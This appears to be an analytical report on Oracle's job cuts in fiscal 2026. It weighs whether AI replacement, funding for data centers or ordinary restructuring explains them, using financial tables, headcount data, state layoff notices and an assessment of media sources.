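Oracle's September release did not mention the company's own use of AI or the size of its teams. Its quarterly filing the next day did mention AI, in a description of the restructuring plan repeated almost word for word from the annual report, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026). Oracle therefore still listed AI as one of the ways to carry out the plan when it added $700 million to the budget.

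Magouyrk was less satisfied in a message to staff, telling them that AI was speeding up coding inside Oracle but not getting products to customers fast enough, according to Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Co-CEO Warns AI Coding Gains Are Not Reaching Customers*. The account is second-hand, but the remark is useful because Magouyrk was not trying to impress investors. It supports the claim that Oracle's programmers wrote code faster. It also weakens the inference that Oracle needed fewer people, because someone still has to test, secure and release the code. Four days earlier, Scott had reported that Maxson rejected the phrase "doing more with less", which is close to what Oracle claimed for its developers in March.

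### Jobs that Oracle expected AI to take over

Bloomberg's report from early March is better evidence of what managers were thinking, because its sources were inside the company and spoke before Oracle had announced anything. Ford (2026) wrote in *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* that the cuts would reach several divisions and target roles that Oracle expected to shrink as it adopted AI. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly set to axe thousands of jobs and freeze hiring* adds that this came from two of Bloomberg's sources, who spoke of job categories that Oracle expected to "backfill" with AI, meaning that AI would replace people who had left.

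That describes an anticipatory cut. Some AI tools may already have been doing the work in March, which would make those cuts substitution, but neither account gives an example. Oracle's own release does describe coding tools that were already in use. The spring layoffs could therefore have included both kinds of cut, with substitution more likely among programmers and anticipation more likely elsewhere.

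Only two anonymous sources support this account, and they described a plan that Oracle could still change. Ford also presented the cuts as a way to manage cash while Oracle built data centers. Both reasons can be true. If the cash shortage determined how many jobs Oracle cut and AI only influenced which ones, the layoff as a whole was a cost-cutting measure.

According to the same reports, Oracle was also reviewing open posts in its cloud division, which Bloomberg's sources took to mean a hiring slowdown or freeze. Tom's Hardware found this puzzling because Oracle needed that division to carry out its AI plans. AI tools could have reduced the need for new cloud engineers, but the review fits the cash explanation better, since a company short of money would stop hiring even in its fastest-growing business.

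### Revenue per employee

Oracle's revenue per employee, based on staff at the end of each fiscal year, rose 35%, from about $354,000 in fiscal 2025 to $478,000 in fiscal 2026. Most of that increase has explanations other than a jump in productivity.

Most of Oracle's revenue growth came from OCI, its cloud infrastructure business, which supplied $7.9 billion of the year's $10.0 billion increase. Customers who rent AI chips are paying mostly for chips, buildings and electricity. When Oracle opens a large data center, its revenue can rise by billions of dollars with few additional staff, whether or not its employees use AI tools.

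| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | $57.4 billion | $67.4 billion | +17% |
| Employees at year-end | 162,000 | 141,000 | −13% |
| Revenue per year-end employee | $354,000 | $478,000 | +35% |
| Revenue without OCI | $47.2 billion | $49.3 billion | +4% |
| The same per year-end employee | $291,000 | $350,000 | +20% |

Without OCI's revenue, the increase is 20%. This is still a rough figure because it includes OCI's employees, whose number Oracle does not publish.

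Using year-end headcount also exaggerates the change. The largest round of layoffs came two months before the end of the fiscal year, so many of the people missing from the count of 141,000 had helped earn that year's revenue. If Oracle averaged 151,500 employees in fiscal 2026, halfway between the two year-end figures, and had 162,000 throughout fiscal 2025, then non-OCI revenue per employee rose by about 12%. The real increase was probably smaller, because so many people left late in the year that average headcount was probably above the halfway point.

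Even this smaller increase does not show that AI contributed. Revenue outside OCI grew by only 4%, and the rest of the increase comes from dividing that revenue by fewer employees. Any company that lays off a tenth of its staff will report higher revenue per employee for a while, because customers, including those who pay Oracle for support, keep paying under contracts they have already signed.

A better test is whether revenue holds up once the employees have been gone for some time, and so far it has. Oracle's revenue without OCI was about $11.9 billion from June to August 2026, roughly 3% more than in the same months of 2025. Oracle could evidently do without many of these people for at least a few months. But we can't tell from revenue alone whether AI did their work, the remaining staff worked harder, Oracle stopped doing some of the work, or it had employed too many people in the first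 place.

### More services revenue at lower cost

Oracle's services business is a fairer test than the company as a whole. It plans, installs and adapts software for customers and helps them run it, so they pay mainly for people's work, not chips. In fiscal 2026 its revenue rose 10%, to $5.7 billion, while its expenses fell 1%, according to Oracle. Each dollar of revenue therefore cost about 10% less to earn than the year before.

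This is what one would expect if AI agents had taken over part of the consultants' work, such as converting a customer's old data or testing a new installation. It is probably the best evidence in the accounts that AI replaced workers, but services companies have several older ways to get the same result.

One is to move work to countries with lower wages. Oracle describes its consulting as a "global, blended delivery model", which combines local consultants with staff in global delivery centers. If a larger share of the work went to lower-wage countries, expenses would fall even without AI. Oracle could also have laid off consultants who were between projects, so that the rest spent more of their time on work customers paid for. Higher prices, or a shift toward more profitable kinds of service, would have a similar effect.

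Oracle also spent $37 million more on outside contractors for its services business. Contractors, rather than AI, may have done some of the work of people who had left, but they can explain only a little of the improvement. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, $37 million pays for 370 contractors, in a business that still had 34,000 employees. Even at $40,000 each, it pays for fewer than 1,000. However, one would also expect spending on contractors to rise if Oracle had cut some jobs before AI was ready to do the work.

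The timing of Oracle's own products is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. In September 2026, Sicilia announced that Oracle would unveil an "agentic AI accelerator" the following month. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes him as saying that the accelerator's agents, working alongside Oracle's and customers' teams, "will automate and orchestrate implementation". Implementation, the work of getting software running at a customer, is much of what Oracle's consultants do. Oracle was therefore still presenting large-scale automation of this work as new more than three months after the fiscal year ended. Its consultants may have used earlier versions, but Oracle did not credit those versions with the year's results.

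Growth in services revenue has slowed since the cuts, from 13% in March to May to 5% in June to August. Oracle may have lost some capacity to take on projects, which should not have happened if AI had fully replaced the people who left. Weaker demand may also explain the slowdown, and one quarter of data is too little to separate the two explanations.

### What AI could do when Oracle chose the jobs

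AI tools improved quickly during 2026, so what they could do by the end of the year is a poor guide to why Oracle cut jobs in March, let alone in the summer of 2025. The evidence is strongest for coding, where SIEPR cites research showing improvements of 10% to 30%. Those figures allow a rough estimate of how many programming jobs AI could have replaced at Oracle.

Suppose that each of the 43,000 people left in research and development gets 10% more done than before. They can then do the work of 47,300 people, so Oracle needs 4,300 fewer than it would have without the gain. If each gets 30% more done, they can do the work of 55,900, and Oracle needs 12,900 fewer.

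Both numbers tend to be too high, because not everyone in research and development writes code and because they assume that Oracle wanted no more software than before. Oracle told investors in March that it was building more. The numbers could also be too low, because the tools Oracle had in spring 2026 may have been better than the ones in the research. The estimate suggests that AI could have replaced several thousand programmers, which would be a substantial part of the year's cuts, but coding tools alone are unlikely to account for most of a net fall of 21,000.

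Oracle's research and development spending does not show a big saving yet. It rose 4% to $10.3 billion in fiscal 2026, after growing 11% the year before. Smaller teams would slow spending growth, but so would ordinary cost-cutting. Programmers who left on 31 March were also paid for ten months of the fiscal year, so any saving from the spring cuts would mostly appear in fiscal 2027.

Outside coding, Oracle's AI agents were at an earlier stage. Constellation Research reports that customers had more than 2,300 of them in regular use by the end of August 2026, up 90% in three months. The agents completed more than 3.5 million runs between June and August, nearly twice as many as in the quarter when Oracle sent its layoff emails. That is still only about 38,000 runs a day across all customers, and one run may be a small task.

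These figures measure customers' use of the agents, and Oracle's own departments may have been ahead of its customers. Oracle's March, June and September releases gave no comparable number for its own staff. The company could have reported how many support requests or invoices its agents handled before and after the cuts, which would be far stronger evidence than revenue per employee. Based on what Oracle has published, it is credible that AI replaced some programmers in the spring. Oracle more likely cut most of the other jobs in anticipation, as Bloomberg's sources described.

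### Two stories without a traceable source

The most vivid example of AI replacing Oracle staff concerns 47 database administrators in Austin, Texas. The Next Web, citing a report in Time, says automated systems took over the team's work, with three senior architects supervising the systems. It says it could not verify the example from Oracle's own disclosures. It also writes that Oracle "has described" replacing entire teams of database administrators with AI agents, but it does not say where Oracle described this.

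The closest passage in the annual report describes a product, the Autonomous AI Database, which Oracle says is "designed to be self-driving", "engineered to lower labor costs" and able to handle routine maintenance, tuning, security patches and backups. These are everyday duties of a database administrator, which makes the Austin story believable. But Oracle was describing what customers can buy, and it did not write that it had dismissed its own administrators. The story should not count as evidence until someone produces the original report or a named person who worked on the team. Even if true, it would account for only 47 of the 21,000 job cuts, or about 0.2%.

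The other story attributes the phrase "generational reallocation of capital" to Safra Catz, but it circulates on an aggregator site that gets her job wrong. Catz stepped down as Oracle's chief executive in September 2025 and has been executive vice chair of the board since then. That error makes the site a poor source for her exact words, and without a recording, transcript or interview to support it, the quotation should not count as evidence either. If it were genuine, it would support a different explanation, that Oracle cut jobs to pay for data centers.

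## The case that the cuts paid for data centers

In fiscal 2026, Oracle borrowed and sold shares to cover its negative free cash flow, and its workforce shrank by 13%. Several analysts and reporters concluded from this that Oracle was cutting jobs to raise cash.

Oracle needed cash, but the payroll saving was small compared with what it needed. On a cautious estimate, a full year's saving would pay for about two and a half weeks of the company's fiscal 2026 capital expenditure. The argument is stronger if Oracle meant the saving to reassure lenders, because it would roughly cover the interest on the bonds Oracle sold that year.

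### The gap in Oracle's cash

Two years earlier, Oracle had plenty of cash left over after paying for its buildings and equipment.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash from operations | $18.7 billion | $20.8 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $6.9 billion | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | $11.8 billion | −$0.4 billion | −$23.7 billion |
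| Interest expense | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Dividends paid | $4.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Restructuring charges | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.8 billion |

Oracle's cash from operations grew by 54% to $32.0 billion in fiscal 2026, while its capital expenditure grew by 162%. Oracle says customers paid $4.6 billion of that cash well in advance. Without those payments, capital expenditure would have exceeded cash from operations by $28.3 billion.

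Oracle raised far more than it needed to fill the gap. It sold $18.0 billion of bonds in September 2025 and another $25.0 billion in February 2026. It also raised $5.0 billion from preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares, and $4.3 billion by selling its stake in the chip company Ampere. After paying dividends and repaying older debts, it ended the year with $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Its debt rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion.

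In June 2026, Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told analysts to expect roughly $70 billion of net capital expenditure in fiscal 2027, The Next Web reported. She said reported spending would be $20 billion to $25 billion higher because of prepayments for components, bringing it to at least $90 billion. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion during the year, half of it by selling new shares, and did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026.

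These plans have tended to grow. In March, Oracle was still forecasting $50 billion of capital expenditure for fiscal 2026, but it spent $5.7 billion more. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk attributed the overrun to more expensive components and a decision to build faster to bring in revenue sooner, according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*.

Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.5 billion from June to August 2026, the latest quarter it has reported, and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Oracle reported $23 billion of cash from operations, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Its operating income was only $6.7 billion, so customers' advance payments probably supplied much of the cash. Oracle also completed its $20 billion share sale. It should report its next results in mid-December, and FN2's *Oracle Corporation earnings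 overview* lists the date as December 14.

### Who made the argument, and when

In a January 2026 note, before the February fundraising, TD Cowen estimated that large job cuts could free $8 billion to $10 billion a year. The note is early evidence that people on Wall Street saw Oracle's payroll as a source of money, but not that Oracle's managers did, since a bank can estimate the savings from cuts that a company isn't considering.

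Bloomberg's report in early March came closer to the managers' reasoning, but other outlets summarized it differently. Ford described the planned cuts as a response to a cash crunch. According to Gerut, Oracle was considering them to rebalance its workforce and move further from software licensing into cloud infrastructure. Gerut's account is closer to ordinary restructuring, although a company can change its strategy and save money with the same layoff.

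After the emails of 31 March, Quartz called financial pressure from the data center program the "primary driver" of the cuts, though it named nobody at Oracle who ranked the reasons that way. It also cited Wall Street projections, reported by Bloomberg, that Oracle's cash flow would stay negative for several years before the investment began to pay off around 2030. Quartz concluded that AI had not replaced these workers, but a few paragraphs earlier it said that some of the jobs were the kinds Oracle expected to need less because of AI. Both can be true only if Oracle was cutting some jobs before AI could do them.

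McIntyre revived the argument in June, after the annual report. He said Oracle was in financial trouble, citing its negative cash flow, its fundraising and a 14% fall in its share price over a year, and argued that it was trying to compete with Microsoft and Alphabet without having as much money.

It is too strong to say that Oracle was in financial trouble. It had net income of $17.1 billion in fiscal 2026, and it told investors that its cash, operations and available financing would cover its needs for at least the next twelve months. The share price is a poor guide because the picture changes so much with the dates chosen. Including dividends, Oracle's shares returned 38% over the fiscal year that ended on 31 May, then fell sharply in June.

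A profitable company can still run short of cash if it builds data centers years before customers finish paying for them. Oracle could therefore have cut jobs to help fund construction without being a failing company. Its managers would only have had to expect several years of large cash shortfalls and want lower costs before asking investors for more money.

### What 21,000 fewer jobs could save

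The net fall of 21,000 jobs is the right number for estimating payroll savings, even though it is a poor measure of layoffs. If Oracle lays off one person and hires another at the same salary, its payroll stays the same.

The cost of each job is harder to establish. Quartz did not give the number of cuts behind TD Cowen's estimate, but the range usually cited with the note is 20,000 to 30,000. Saving $8 billion from 20,000 jobs works out to $400,000 a job, and saving $10 billion from 30,000 works out to about $333,000. At those rates, cutting 21,000 jobs would save between $7.0 billion and $8.4 billion a year.

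Oracle's accounts suggest that TD Cowen's estimated savings of $333,000 or more per job are too high. Oracle's operating expenses in fiscal 2026, excluding restructuring and the amortization of past acquisitions, were $43.2 billion. That is about $285,000 per employee, based on an average workforce of roughly 151,500. Even this figure includes electricity, rent and depreciation for data centers, costs that remain when an employee leaves. To save as much as TD Cowen estimated, Oracle would have had to cut unusually expensive employees, or the estimate must include savings beyond payroll.

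Two parts of the company give a better idea of what an employee costs. The services business spent $4.6 billion and had 34,000 employees at the end of the year, or about $134,000 each, including spending on outside contractors and offices. Research and development spent $10.3 billion and had 43,000 employees, or about $239,000 each, including stock awards that cost Oracle no cash. For a layoff spread over many countries and departments, $120,000 a job is a reasonable, perhaps low, assumption, and $239,000 is a generous upper estimate.

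| Assumed saving per job | Saving per year | Share of fiscal 2026 capital expenditure | Share of the $23.7 billion gap | Time to recover $1.78 billion of restructuring charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $120,000 | $2.5 billion | 5% | 11% | 8.5 months |
| $239,000 | $5.0 billion | 9% | 21% | 4.3 months |
| $333,000 | $7.0 billion | 13% | 30% | 3.0 months |
| $400,000 | $8.4 billion | 15% | 35% | 2.5 months |

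In the first row, Oracle frees up $2.5 billion a year, less than half the amount by which it overshot its capital expenditure forecast. It would spend that in eight days at its June to August 2026 pace. Even at TD Cowen's rates, the savings would cover only about a third of the gap, so Oracle would have needed to borrow heavily whatever it did with its payroll.

The savings also arrive late. At $120,000 a job, the $1.78 billion restructuring charge uses up most of the first full year's saving and leaves about $740 million. In fiscal 2026, the cuts may have cost Oracle more cash than they saved. If half of the 21,000 jobs ended at the beginning of November 2025 and the other half on 31 March 2026, Oracle would have saved about $0.9 billion in pay by the end of May. By then it had paid out $1.3 billion under its restructuring plans, mostly in severance. If the employees were more expensive,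 the year's savings would slightly exceed those payments.

On the lower estimate, the layoffs did not pay for any of the data centers Oracle built in fiscal 2026 and could only help pay for later ones. That fits a company preparing for years of heavy spending, but not one that needed money by the end of the quarter.

### Did the cuts follow the cash?

The timing over three years favors the funding explanation, since larger layoffs coincided with a large cash gap rather than with heavier spending alone. In fiscal 2025, Oracle tripled its capital expenditure, but cash from operations still covered almost all of it, and restructuring charges fell by a quarter. In fiscal 2026, cash from operations fell far short of capital expenditure, and restructuring charges rose sixfold.

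Three years of data are weak evidence of a pattern. AI coding tools improved over the same period, so if AI had replaced Oracle's programmers, we would also expect more layoffs in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025.

The order of events in early 2026 makes a cash emergency unlikely. In the first week of February, Oracle arranged its $20 billion share program, sold $25.0 billion of notes and issued the preferred stock. On 6 March it replaced a $6 billion bank credit line with one of $10 billion. The layoff emails went out more than three weeks later. By the end of May, Oracle had not borrowed on the new credit line or sold any shares under the program.

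The quarter of the layoffs was also not especially bad for cash. According to Axios' *Oracle's data center spending worries investors*, Oracle's free cash flow from March to May was minus $1.87 billion, only 8% of the year's total shortfall. Managers planned the cuts before they could know that figure, but they knew they had just raised $30 billion.

The September layoffs followed a similar sequence, beginning only days after Oracle finished selling $20 billion of shares and reported record first-quarter cash from operations. If Oracle cut the jobs to save money, it must have needed that money for its spending over the next few years.

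### Lenders and the credit rating

A company that plans to borrow for years has to care about its credit rating, a rating agency's judgment of how likely it is to repay its debts. Ratings fall into two broad bands, investment grade and the riskier "junk". Many funds can't hold junk bonds, so a company downgraded to junk loses some of its lenders and pays higher interest to the rest.

Oracle had little room to borrow more. Gerut reported that Moody's rated it Baa2 in March 2026, two steps above junk and below Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Magouyrk had told investors the previous quarter that Oracle was committed to keeping its investment-grade rating. He also said it would need to borrow less than the $100 billion some analysts expected, and perhaps substantially less.

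The terms of Oracle's bonds suggest that lenders had become warier. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the annual rate on its new thirty-year notes rose from 5.95% to 6.70%, and the rate on its new ten-year notes rose from 5.20% to 5.70%. Some of the increase may reflect interest rates in general rather than concern about Oracle.

A shareholder filed a proposed class action against Oracle in Delaware on 3 February 2026, alleging that the company and several of its leaders had made misleading statements about the cloud infrastructure business. Oracle says it has strong defenses and does not expect a material effect on its finances. Bondholders had sued separately in January, alleging that Oracle had not told buyers of its September notes how much more it would need to borrow. The allegations are unproven and concern Oracle's disclosures, not its layoffs, but the lawsuits show that its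 borrowing had become contentious before the spring cuts.

According to Oracle's annual report, a credit downgrade could raise the interest on some of its debt and make short-term borrowing harder. It could also affect the terms or availability of data center leases, force Oracle to put up more collateral, and make it ineligible to contract with certain customers. These risks were more serious because Oracle had $260 billion of leases still to begin.

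A modest payroll saving can matter to lenders, who often compare a company's debt with its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Oracle's operating income plus depreciation and amortization came to about $29.9 billion in fiscal 2026, and its debt was 4.3 times that. Adding $2.5 billion of savings to those earnings would lower the ratio to 4.0. Oracle would have to repay about $10 billion of debt to get the same improvement.

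That calculation slightly overstates the effect, since the people who left in 2025 had already lowered costs for part of the year. Rating agencies also adjust the figures, for example by counting leases as debt. Even with these adjustments, a saving that recurs every year matters more to a lender than a comparison with one year's construction budget suggests.

Interest on the $43.0 billion of notes that Oracle sold in fiscal 2026 comes to about $2.4 billion a year, based on the rates on the individual notes. The low estimate of the payroll saving is $2.5 billion a year, so once the severance was paid, the cuts could cover the interest on all that borrowing. Comparing the saving with interest makes the funding explanation much more believable than comparing it with capital expenditure does, though nobody can show that Oracle planned the cuts with this sum in mind.

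The pressure came from Oracle's credit rating and from future lenders. Oracle was not about to break a loan agreement. Its new credit line requires EBITDA, as the agreement defines it, to be at least three times net interest expense, and the ratio was nearly eight based on the figures in its accounts.

Oracle has not said that it cut jobs to pay for data centers. Atlassian, by contrast, said that its cuts would help fund AI investment. Oracle wrote only that investments in its cloud business had offset some of the savings from its restructuring. This confirms that some of the money went into the cloud business, but it doesn't show that Oracle made the cuts for that purpose.

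### What shareholders made of it

Oracle's shares rose about 5% on the afternoon of the March layoffs, adding some $20 billion to the value of a company then worth around $400 billion. That gain equals eight years of savings from the cuts at $120,000 a job, so lower costs could plausibly explain a rise of that size.

The share price reaction is weak evidence of why Oracle made the cuts. Investors would welcome a smaller payroll if it eased the cash gap, and just as much if AI had made the employees unnecessary. Broader market moves also affect a share price on any given day.

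Investors' worries were clearer after the June results. Oracle beat forecasts for revenue and earnings per share, but its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading according to The Next Web, and about 11% according to Axios. The outlets probably took their figures at different times that evening. Both linked the fall to heavy spending and the plan to raise another $40 billion.

This drop came ten weeks after the March emails, so it can't have caused them. It could have influenced the layoffs that managers were preparing in August. By then, Oracle's leaders had seen that shareholders would sell after a good quarter if it came with a larger bill for data centers.

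### Other ways to find the money

Oracle had easier ways to get $2.5 billion a year if that was all it wanted. It paid $5.8 billion in dividends in fiscal 2026, over $1 billion more than the year before, and raised the dividend per ordinary share from $1.70 to $2.00. Canceling that increase would have saved about $860 million without layoffs, or a third of the low estimate of $2.5 billion.

But companies are reluctant to cut or freeze a dividend because shareholders read it as a sign of distress. Oracle did reduce its share buybacks, a cut shareholders were less likely to notice. It spent $93 million on them, down from $600 million in fiscal 2025 and $1.2 billion in fiscal 2024. So Oracle was watching its cash, but it protected the dividend while it cut staff.

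Customers were a much larger source of money than the job cuts. By June 2026, they had paid in advance for, or agreed to supply, $75 billion of the hardware in Oracle's large AI contracts. Oracle said this substantially reduced the capital it had to raise. One such contract can narrow the cash gap more than any layoff Oracle could make. Oracle also quickly raised $20 billion over the summer by selling shares, which equals eight years of payroll savings from the cuts, by the low estimate.

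These alternatives weaken the claim that Oracle had to cut jobs to keep building, but the cuts could still have been one of several ways it paid for construction. Selling shares dilutes existing owners, borrowing adds interest, and a customer's prepayment arrives only once, whereas a smaller payroll lowers costs every year. A finance department facing funding gaps until 2030 would probably want to use all four.

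A shortage of cash also doesn't determine which jobs to cut. Oracle could have saved the same $2.5 billion by closing a weak product, moving work to cheaper countries, or removing a layer of managers. Bloomberg's sources said Oracle was looking partly at jobs it expected AI to take over, which a need for money alone can't explain.

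## Which jobs were cut, and what the pattern shows

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of job cuts. If AI was doing the work, or managers expected it to, the cuts should fall hardest on software developers, support staff and others whose tasks AI handles well, in growing businesses as well as shrinking ones. If Oracle needed cash, the cuts should fall where staff are expensive or sales are slow, or every department should have a savings target. Ordinary restructuring should concentrate on declining products and acquired businesses, which at Oracle are software licenses and Oracle Health, the medical records business it bought as Cerner for $28.3 billion in 2022.

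Oracle cut jobs in every part of the company. Research and development shrank at about the average rate, sales shrank much faster, and the US lost a larger share of its staff than other countries did. Oracle also divided severance costs among its businesses in much the same proportions as in its previous, smaller restructuring. The pattern looks most like a broad savings drive carried out in Oracle's usual way, though it is better evidence of how managers chose which jobs to cut than of why they cut so many.

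### Headcount by function and region

Oracle broke down its workforce by line of business and region in its fiscal 2025 annual report. The table compares those figures with the ones it published a year later.

| | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Change in % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 | −14% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 | −8% |
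| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 | −19% |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 | −10% |
| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 | −33% |
| **Total** | **162,000** | **141,000** | **−21,000** | **−13%** |
| United States | 58,000 | 49,000 | −9,000 | −16% |
| Other countries | 104,000 | 92,000 | −12,000 | −12% |

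Oracle appears to round these figures to the nearest thousand, which affects the percentages most in small departments. Hardware could have lost almost nobody or nearly 2,000 people, so its 33% fall is unreliable. The true fall in research and development is between 12% and 16%.

Research and development, the department most exposed to AI coding tools, shrank at close to the company's average rate. It made up 30.9% of Oracle's workforce before the cuts and 30.5% after them. If Oracle had cut jobs mainly because AI could do them, this share should have dropped noticeably. AI could still have replaced some programmers without this showing in the net figures, because Oracle may have laid off programmers while hiring engineers for its AI business.

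Research and development spending still rose 4%. Employee costs accounted for $234 million of the increase, mostly in stock awards, and computer equipment for another $132 million. If AI had replaced developers throughout the year, employee costs should have fallen while computing costs rose. Only computing costs moved as expected, and Oracle did not say what the equipment was for. This is weak evidence, though, because people who left in the spring were paid for most of the year.

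Sales and marketing had the largest reliably measured percentage fall in jobs. License sales dropped 9%, and much of Oracle's new business came from a few enormous contracts, which need far fewer salespeople than thousands of small ones. This supports ordinary restructuring as an explanation. But Oracle's cloud applications, which need a large sales force, grew by 11%, so weak demand can't explain all of the job losses. AI can also draft sales emails and look for potential customers, and cutting sales jobs would save money whether or not AI could do the work.

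The regional figures fit cost-cutting better than a retreat from weak markets. The Americas supplied 88% of Oracle's revenue growth, after adjusting for exchange rates, yet Oracle's workforce shrank faster in the US, where staff are generally more expensive, than in the rest of the world. If the US workforce had shrunk at the same rate as the rest, it would have kept about 2,300 more jobs, although rounding makes that number very approximate.

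### What the state layoff notices add

The federal WARN Act requires US employers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, and these notices are the firmest public evidence of who lost their jobs. In spring 2026, Oracle gave notice of 539 job cuts in Missouri and 491 in Washington state. *Oracle America*, a compilation of state filings from US WARN layoff notices, also lists 702 in California and 62 in New York. Its figures need some caution because it lists 475 cuts in Washington, not 491.

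These 1,794 jobs equal a fifth of the net fall in the US, and many of them may not be part of it. The separations in Washington and California took effect on 1 June, one day after Oracle counted its staff for the annual report. Those in Missouri took effect between 26 May and 1 June, and those in New York on 1 July. People whose last working day was 31 March could therefore still have been employees on 31 May. If Oracle counted all of them, the reduction in its US workforce was closer to 19% than 16%, and the remaining cuts will appear in its fiscal 2027 figures.

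In its notice to Missouri, Oracle (2026) listed every job title at its Kansas City campus and how many people with that title it was laying off. Grouped by type of work, they look like this:

| Type of work | Jobs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product, program and project managers | 106 | 20% |
| Software developers | 85 | 16% |
| Sales | 69 | 13% |
| Consultants | 61 | 11% |
| Systems analysts | 37 | 7% |
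| Software testers | 12 | 2% |
| Database administrators | 4 | 1% |
| Everyone else | 165 | 31% |

Even counting every title that contains "developer" or "software development", technical development jobs make up only 24% of the total. The largest group is people who plan products and coordinate projects. AI doesn't obviously do most of that work, but smaller programming teams need less coordination, so coding tools could have indirectly made some of these jobs unnecessary. Companies have also long cut managers to save money.

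Some of the smaller entries fit the AI explanation better. Oracle cut 30 junior telephone and internet sales jobs and five people who worked on clinical terminology, the standard medical vocabulary used in patient records. Language models seem well suited to parts of both jobs. Of the 85 software developers, 47 were in the two lowest grades, where AI tools might replace people most easily. However, Oracle did not disclose how many people it employed in each grade, so those two grades may have had the most developers to begin with.

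The Missouri list includes four database administrators and shows no sign that Oracle cut database administrators more widely. It does not disprove the unverified story that Oracle replaced whole teams of them with AI, because the team in that story was supposedly in Texas.

In Washington, by contrast, about 57% of the 491 jobs cut were in software development. More than 230 belonged to software developers, and another 48 had "software development" titles, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Oracle cuts 491 jobs in Washington state as it embraces AI-led engineering*. Oracle built up its Seattle offices to hire engineers, so almost any layoff there would hit many developers, and the high share is not strong evidence that AI drove the cuts.

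Other technology companies in Washington state were also laying people off. More than 11,000 tech workers there lost their jobs between May 2025 and April 2026, according to Revelio Labs data reported in *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026). Separating AI's effect from the local mix of jobs would require comparing the share of Oracle's Seattle developers who lost their jobs with the share of its other staff there who did, but Oracle has not published those figures.

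### Did Oracle Health lose 8,000 to 10,000 people?

The Next Web wrote that Oracle Health let go 8,000 to 10,000 employees, "according to TD Cowen estimates", but it gave no date or title for the bank's estimates. This is the most specific claim about a single division.

The numbers match a different estimate in TD Cowen's January note, the $8 billion to $10 billion that Oracle might save by cutting jobs. The trade publication Capacity (2026) reported on the note on 2 February. It put the possible cuts at up to 30,000 jobs across Oracle and separately mentioned Cerner as a business that Oracle could sell to raise money. Someone who confused these points could easily have turned billions of dollars into thousands of Oracle Health employees. The Oracle Health figure is probably a garbled version of the savings estimate, unless it appears in a later TD Cowen note.

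Capacity's article was published two months before Oracle sent the March emails, which also supports the suspicion that the widely repeated figure of 30,000 layoffs began as a forecast.

The claimed cuts at Oracle Health would be implausibly large anyway, at 38% to 48% of the whole company's net fall in headcount. Cerner once employed about 30,000 people worldwide, according to Lieberman in *Cerner Will Layoff At Least 100 Kansas City-Area Employees* (an undated repost), but it had shrunk a good deal since. By 2024 Oracle had just over 6,000 employees in Kansas City, more than 5,000 fewer than three years earlier, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the health technology site HIT Consultant.

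*Oracle Lays Off 539 Kansas City Employees* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the cuts in the spring notice were at the former Cerner headquarters. The 539 cuts equal about 9% of that 2024 workforce. The percentage was higher if the office had shrunk further by 2026, and Oracle may have cut Oracle Health more deeply elsewhere. But nothing in the notice suggests losses on the scale The Next Web reported.

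Oracle nevertheless had ordinary business reasons to restructure Oracle Health. Within months of buying Cerner, Oracle planned to close two of its Kansas City-area campuses and move their work to a third, according to *Oracle Cerner to close 2 Kansas City-area campuses* in Becker's Hospital Review. The business has lost 57 acute care clients since 2022, HIT Consultant reports, citing the research firm KLAS.

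Losing a client can lead to job cuts. In February 2024, Oracle Health gave notice to 124 people who ran health technology for CoxHealth, a Missouri hospital system that was moving to Epic, Oracle Health's main rival. CoxHealth offered them jobs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health lays off 124 as health system moves to Epic*. The loss of the client is enough to explain that layoff, without Oracle's AI tools or data center costs, and similar losses probably account for some of the cuts in fiscal 2026.

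### Was the cloud business spared?

The Next Web also wrote that Oracle largely spared teams working on OCI and AI services, and expanded some of them. That would fit with Oracle moving money into data centers. But the article gives no source for the claim, and reports on individual rounds of cuts are more mixed.

OCI lost people in the first round, in August 2025. According to CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Employees With OCI, Media Services, Sovereign Cloud*, former employees who posted on LinkedIn had worked on its media services and on sovereign cloud, which keeps a government's or company's data under local control. That round's California notices listed more than 85 software developers and more than 40 development managers, directors or vice presidents. GeekWire, citing the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, reported that the cuts also reached data center technicians and AI project managers.

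Oracle also made heavy cuts that spring in Seattle, where it had hired engineers to compete with Amazon and Microsoft in the cloud. The 491 jobs equal about 13% of the roughly 3,800 people it employed in the area the previous autumn, compared with about 9% in Kansas City. The comparison is rough because the Seattle headcount comes from LinkedIn and the layoff notice includes remote workers. It is still evidence against the claim that Oracle gutted its health business and protected its cloud engineers.

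Oracle laid off 741 people in the Seattle area from August to March, according to Halverson (2026), in *Oracle Laid Off 741 Seattle Employees in One Year. It's Blaming AI*. That is about 18% of the roughly 4,000 employees it had there at the start.

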